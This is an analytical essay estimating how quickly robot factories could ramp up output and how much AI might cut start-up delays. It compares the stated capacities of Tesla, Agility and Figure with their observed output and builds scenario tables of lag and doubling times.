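General-purpose robots would matter most when a specialised machine fails. Tesla rescued the Model 3 by putting people back on the line, and a factory without people would need something equally flexible. A robot with good hands could take over a failed station after a software change, and every other robot could then have the same skill. Tesla hopes to train Optimus partly by having it watch factory workers, and PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* quotes Tesla's vice president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the robot can learn a lot from observing them.

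Better software can also make a scarce part unnecessary. Denain and Rivière note that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (powered joints) per hand, and that if other makers copied this, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers as they assumed. Yet Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. If AI control lets a simple gripper do the job of a complicated hand, the robot maker no longer has to wait for the hand's suppliers.

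AI could help human workers before any of these robots exist. Forethought describes workers wearing phones with cameras while AI advises them on each task. It estimates that this guidance could double workers' productivity and that better-run organisations could then triple it. The estimates compare ordinary workers and firms with the best ones, so they apply better to a mature plant than to a new process that even the best firms have not mastered.

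### Faults that only production reveals

All of this depends heavily on simulation, which is weakest for new processes. The equation RAND fitted to the process plants it studied implies that a plant with half its heat and material balances known from earlier plants would run about 16 points below one with all of them known. Software has improved greatly since 1981, but a simulation of an untried process is still a calculation from theory. Measurements from each working plant would improve the model, so it would be more accurate for the tenth copy of a plant than for the first, even though the first needs it more.

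Rare faults also take time to appear. If a fault affects one robot in 1,000, a factory must build about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The invented factory passed 3,000 in its ninth month. AI might notice an early sign, such as a motor that draws slightly too much current, but only if the fault produces one and a sensor records it.

Wear takes even longer to test. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that Agility assumes a five-year life for the next version of its humanoid, Digit. A robot that works 16 hours a day for five years runs for 29,200 hours, which would take 40 months to reproduce in a test that runs day and night. Engineers shorten such tests by raising loads and speeds, and AI could help them choose the conditions. But harsher conditions can cause failures that would never happen in normal use and miss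 others that would. A firm that starts selling before the test ends takes the same risk as the F-35 programme, though a robot is much easier to recall than a fighter.

Suppliers have to ramp up as well. In AllMind's transcript of a 2026 earnings call, Musk called Optimus the hardest product Tesla had ever had to scale, because everything on it is new. Carmakers can buy wheels and windshields from existing firms, but "with Optimus, there is no supply chain". Yi reports that Musk expects the weakest supplier to set the robot's output, and that each robot has about 10,000 parts. If one part in a thousand is late, every robot is missing ten parts.

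AI in the robot factory does little about this delay while people run the suppliers in the old way. If AI ran the suppliers too, each could ramp faster, and the delay would shrink along the whole chain, back to the first supplier limited by a fixed process time or a lack of raw materials. Tesla's car production shows how one input can hold back a factory. In July 2026 Tesla named battery-pack capacity as the main limit on building more vehicles. In October it still described battery supply as the limit, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). It was expanding pack, cell and material plants to fix this, but those plants have to ramp up too.

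### Furnace linings, chips and permits

Binder's more detailed growth model already includes a version of this sorting. In heavy industries he has AI cut commissioning to roughly a third of its present length. Below that he sets physical floors that AI cannot remove:

- Refractories, the heat-resistant linings of furnaces and kilns, have to cure.
- Concrete hardens by a chemical reaction with water, and he allows two weeks for precast pieces.
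- Catalysts need conditioning before a chemical plant can use them at full strength.
- Crops, trees and cell cultures grow at a biological pace.
- Chip plants need time to raise their yield.

Chip yield differs from the other items on the list because it rises as engineers learn, and AI could speed up much of that learning. A concrete wall, by contrast, needs two weeks regardless of what engineers know. Learning about yield is still limited by the time a wafer spends in the plant, which Binder puts at 90 days for advanced chips. At that speed, a plant can finish four full-length experiments a year if each depends on the last. Binder assumes AI could cut the time to a third, which would allow twelve. So AI would probably make yield rise much faster, but not instantly.

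Robot assembly has few minimum times like these, apart from the time that adhesives take to set and battery cells take to age before testing. Steel, cement, glass and chip plants have many, and a robot economy would need all of these plants. As AI removed other delays, the minimum times would also take up a larger share of each start-up. A month of curing is about 4% of a two-year start-up but about 17% of a six-month one.

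Binder's assumption that permits would take no time is partly a prediction about politics. In its favour, Shanghai showed how fast a willing government can approve a factory, and regulators could use AI to read applications written by other AI systems. A firm that plans to build the same plant many times can also apply for its sites years in advance, before committing steel or machines, so the wait ties up almost no resources.

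Approving a new product is harder to speed up, because nobody can certify a design that does not exist yet. Regulators' trust also takes time to recover after a failure. Boeing waited almost four years after 787 deliveries resumed to regain full authority to certify the planes. Governments may well want more inspections of factories that run without people, at least for the first few. An estimate of zero delay from approvals is reasonable for an economy whose government puts growth above nearly everything else, but too low for most others.

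### Robot makers' own ramps

Robot makers are the obvious place to look for evidence because they build the machines the projections rely on and employ many AI specialists, but AI does not run any of their factories. The table compares their statements with what outsiders know about their output.

| Product | What the company stated | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Agility's Digit | More than 10,000 robots a year eventually (2023) | An estimated 150–500 a year (2026) |
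| Tesla's Optimus | 10,000 robots in 2025 (January 2025) | None doing useful work by January 2026; high-volume line started by October 2026, output unknown |
| Tesla's Cybercab | Capacity above 125,000 a year (July 2026) | 349 on the Texas register in October 2026 |
| Figure's humanoids | Up to 12,000 a year on its first line (2025) | No published accounts |

When Agility Robotics (2023) announced RoboFab, its factory in Salem, Oregon, it expected capacity for hundreds of robots in the first year. Fortune (2024) reported that the company planned thousands the following year. In June 2026 the trade publication The Robot Report still described the factory as designed for up to 10,000 robots a year.

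Agility's accounts provide a check on the estimate of 150 to 500 robots. The company had to file them with the US securities regulator because it is preparing to list its shares through a merger. Crowe reports net sales of 1.8 million dollars in 2025. That would cover about 18 robots for a year at the 102,000 dollars Agility plans to charge to rent out its next model. Digits have also logged more than 65,000 working hours at nine customer sites, about what 32 robots would work in a year of single shifts. Either Agility kept or lent out most of the robots it built, or it built fewer than the estimate.

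Agility's own projections also leave the factory well below capacity. It expects to have about 800 of its new robots at work in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. Reaching those totals would take about 2,100 robots a year until 2030 and then up to about 5,000 a year, including about 1,400 to replace robots that reach the end of their five-year lives. On this schedule, RoboFab would average half of its stated capacity in the early 2030s, up to twelve years after it opened.

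A difficult ramp is not necessarily the reason. GeekWire found that the orders Agility advertises come from one three-year contract for 1,000 robots, a tenth of what the factory is supposed to make in a year. Dynamo, a venture investor, interprets the filing to mean that Agility plans only about $8 million of capital spending from 2026 to 2028. That is a sensible budget for a company with few orders. RoboFab is therefore good evidence that stated capacities can be far too high, but it doesn't help much in estimating how fast a robot factory could ramp if customers were waiting.

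According to Electrek, Musk promised 10,000 Optimus robots for 2025 and conceded in January 2026 that none was doing useful work. Tesla planned in autumn 2025 to have a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*, reported Musk's January warning that early production would be slower than expected. In the April call, he blamed an entirely new supply chain and new technology for the slow start, but still expected "significant numbers" in 2027 (transcript published by EVwire, 2026).

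Tesla converted the factory quickly, though. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the last Model S and Model X left the line in early May, and Tesla announced on 21 October that Optimus production had begun. That took about five and a half months, longer than the planned four but shorter than the six to ten that Denain and Rivière give for refitting an American car plant. Clearing the hall and installing machines went well, but the robot itself is still unfinished.

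The first robots will go to Tesla's own training programme, Optimus Academy. Yi reports that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for it. That is a week's output or less at Musk's target rate for the end of 2027, but early in the ramp it could be most of the line's output for many months. Using these robots to produce data instead of goods slows the first deployments, but it may speed up all later ones if the training works.

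The Cybercab figures are too incomplete to show a production rate. Tesla (2026) built 7,004 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y in the third quarter. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's Cybertruck sales still unimpressive despite cheaper model*, estimates that 7,000 to 8,000 of the 8,295 such vehicles it delivered were Cybertrucks, so few could have been Cybercabs. But according to a note under Tesla's figures, they cover only passenger vehicles sold to customers, so they may exclude cars that Tesla keeps for its own robotaxis. TuttoTech's *Tesla avvia la produzione di Optimus a Fremont* (2026) reports that Cybercabs already carry paying passengers in Austin and that Tesla has promised the first sales by the end of the year.

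Figure, an American start-up, said in 2025 that the first line at its new factory could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. Crowe lists it among the private robot makers that have not disclosed their finances, so outsiders cannot compare that capacity with sales.

Morgan Stanley now expects Chinese companies to ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, up from its January estimate of 14,000, according to a CNBC report relayed by the newsletter The Rundown. That would be about three times the 16,000 that Denain and Rivière estimate for the whole world in 2025, though they believe most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. The increase probably has more to do with suppliers, assemblers and customers in China often being in the same industrial districts than with AI. Still, it suggests that Agility and Tesla may not be typical.

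Nothing in these cases measures the effect of AI on a ramp. That would take monthly output from two similar lines, one with AI help and one without. Companies instead publish claims about single tasks. BMW, for example, has said that simulation in its virtual factory cut one kind of collision check from about four weeks to three days. If that is accurate, it saved planning time, but it doesn't show when the line reached its planned rate.

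### Three settings for the lag and the ramp

Without measurements, a forecaster can assign months to each cause of delay and estimate how many AI would remove. This estimate starts from a plant with a new design that takes 18 months from commitment to the first saleable unit, roughly what Tesla needed in Texas and Shanghai, and another 24 to reach nameplate capacity, as in the earlier discount for a first-of-a-kind factory. The division of these 42 months among causes is a judgement.

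| Cause | No help | Little help | Moderate help | Large help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the first saleable unit** | | | | |
| Permits and certification | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment lead times | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Physical process times in construction | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Skilled labour for building and fitting | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| **During the ramp** | | | | |
| Finding faults and bottlenecks | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
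| Design errors | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Late suppliers and missing inputs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Skilled labour | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Process and test times | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The lag L is half the time before the first unit, as in the growth equation, and the ramp R is all of the second total. The doubling times assume that each factory can supply one new factory a year (k = 1).

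| Setting | L | R | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 9 months | 24 months | 18.0 months |
| Little help | 8 months | 18 months | 16.6 months |
| Moderate help | 6 months | 12 months | 14.5 months |
| Large help | 3 months | 6 months | 11.8 months |

If AI helps only a little, it does the work of a very good engineering office. It reads the sensor data, plans experiments and follows up on orders, while people still fit the machines, run the suppliers and issue the permits. Fault-finding takes a third less time, and the other delays hardly change. This is the safest assumption for plants that open in the next few years, because the humanoid robots Optimus and Digit cannot yet do the manual work and no AI-run supplier exists.

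Moderate help requires AI at the main suppliers as well, and robots that can do most assembly and switch jobs when a station fails. Copying lessons between plants would then cut fault-finding and design errors by more than half. The 12-month ramp in this scenario is only slightly shorter than the 15 months expected of a close copy today, so AI would be helping a new design ramp up about as quickly as a familiar one.

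The large-help setting combines nearly all the gains claimed for AI. Simulation finds most faults before the line runs, robots are as capable as skilled workers, and governments remove all waiting for permits, as Binder assumes. His estimate that robot crews could build a factory in three to six months supports the lag assumed in this setting. The assumed ramp time is harder to defend, because Tesla's Shanghai factory ramped up in six months with a car the company already knew how to build, and this setting requires every new design to ramp up as quickly.

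Adding up the months in the table assumes that the causes of delay follow one another. In a real ramp they overlap, and a faulty machine may mask a late supplier. If the five months of supplier trouble ran alongside the nine months of fault-finding, cutting fault-finding to two months would save four months rather than seven, because the plant would still be waiting for parts. The settings with more help are therefore somewhat too favourable to AI unless it speeds up the suppliers as much as the plant. On the other hand, most plants in a fast-growing economy would be copies, which start with fewer faults to find.

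Even with a lot of help from AI, the doubling time is three and a half months longer than the 8.3 months it would be in an economy with no delays. Process and test times would then make up a third of the ramp, up from a twelfth without AI, and more engineers would do little to shorten them.
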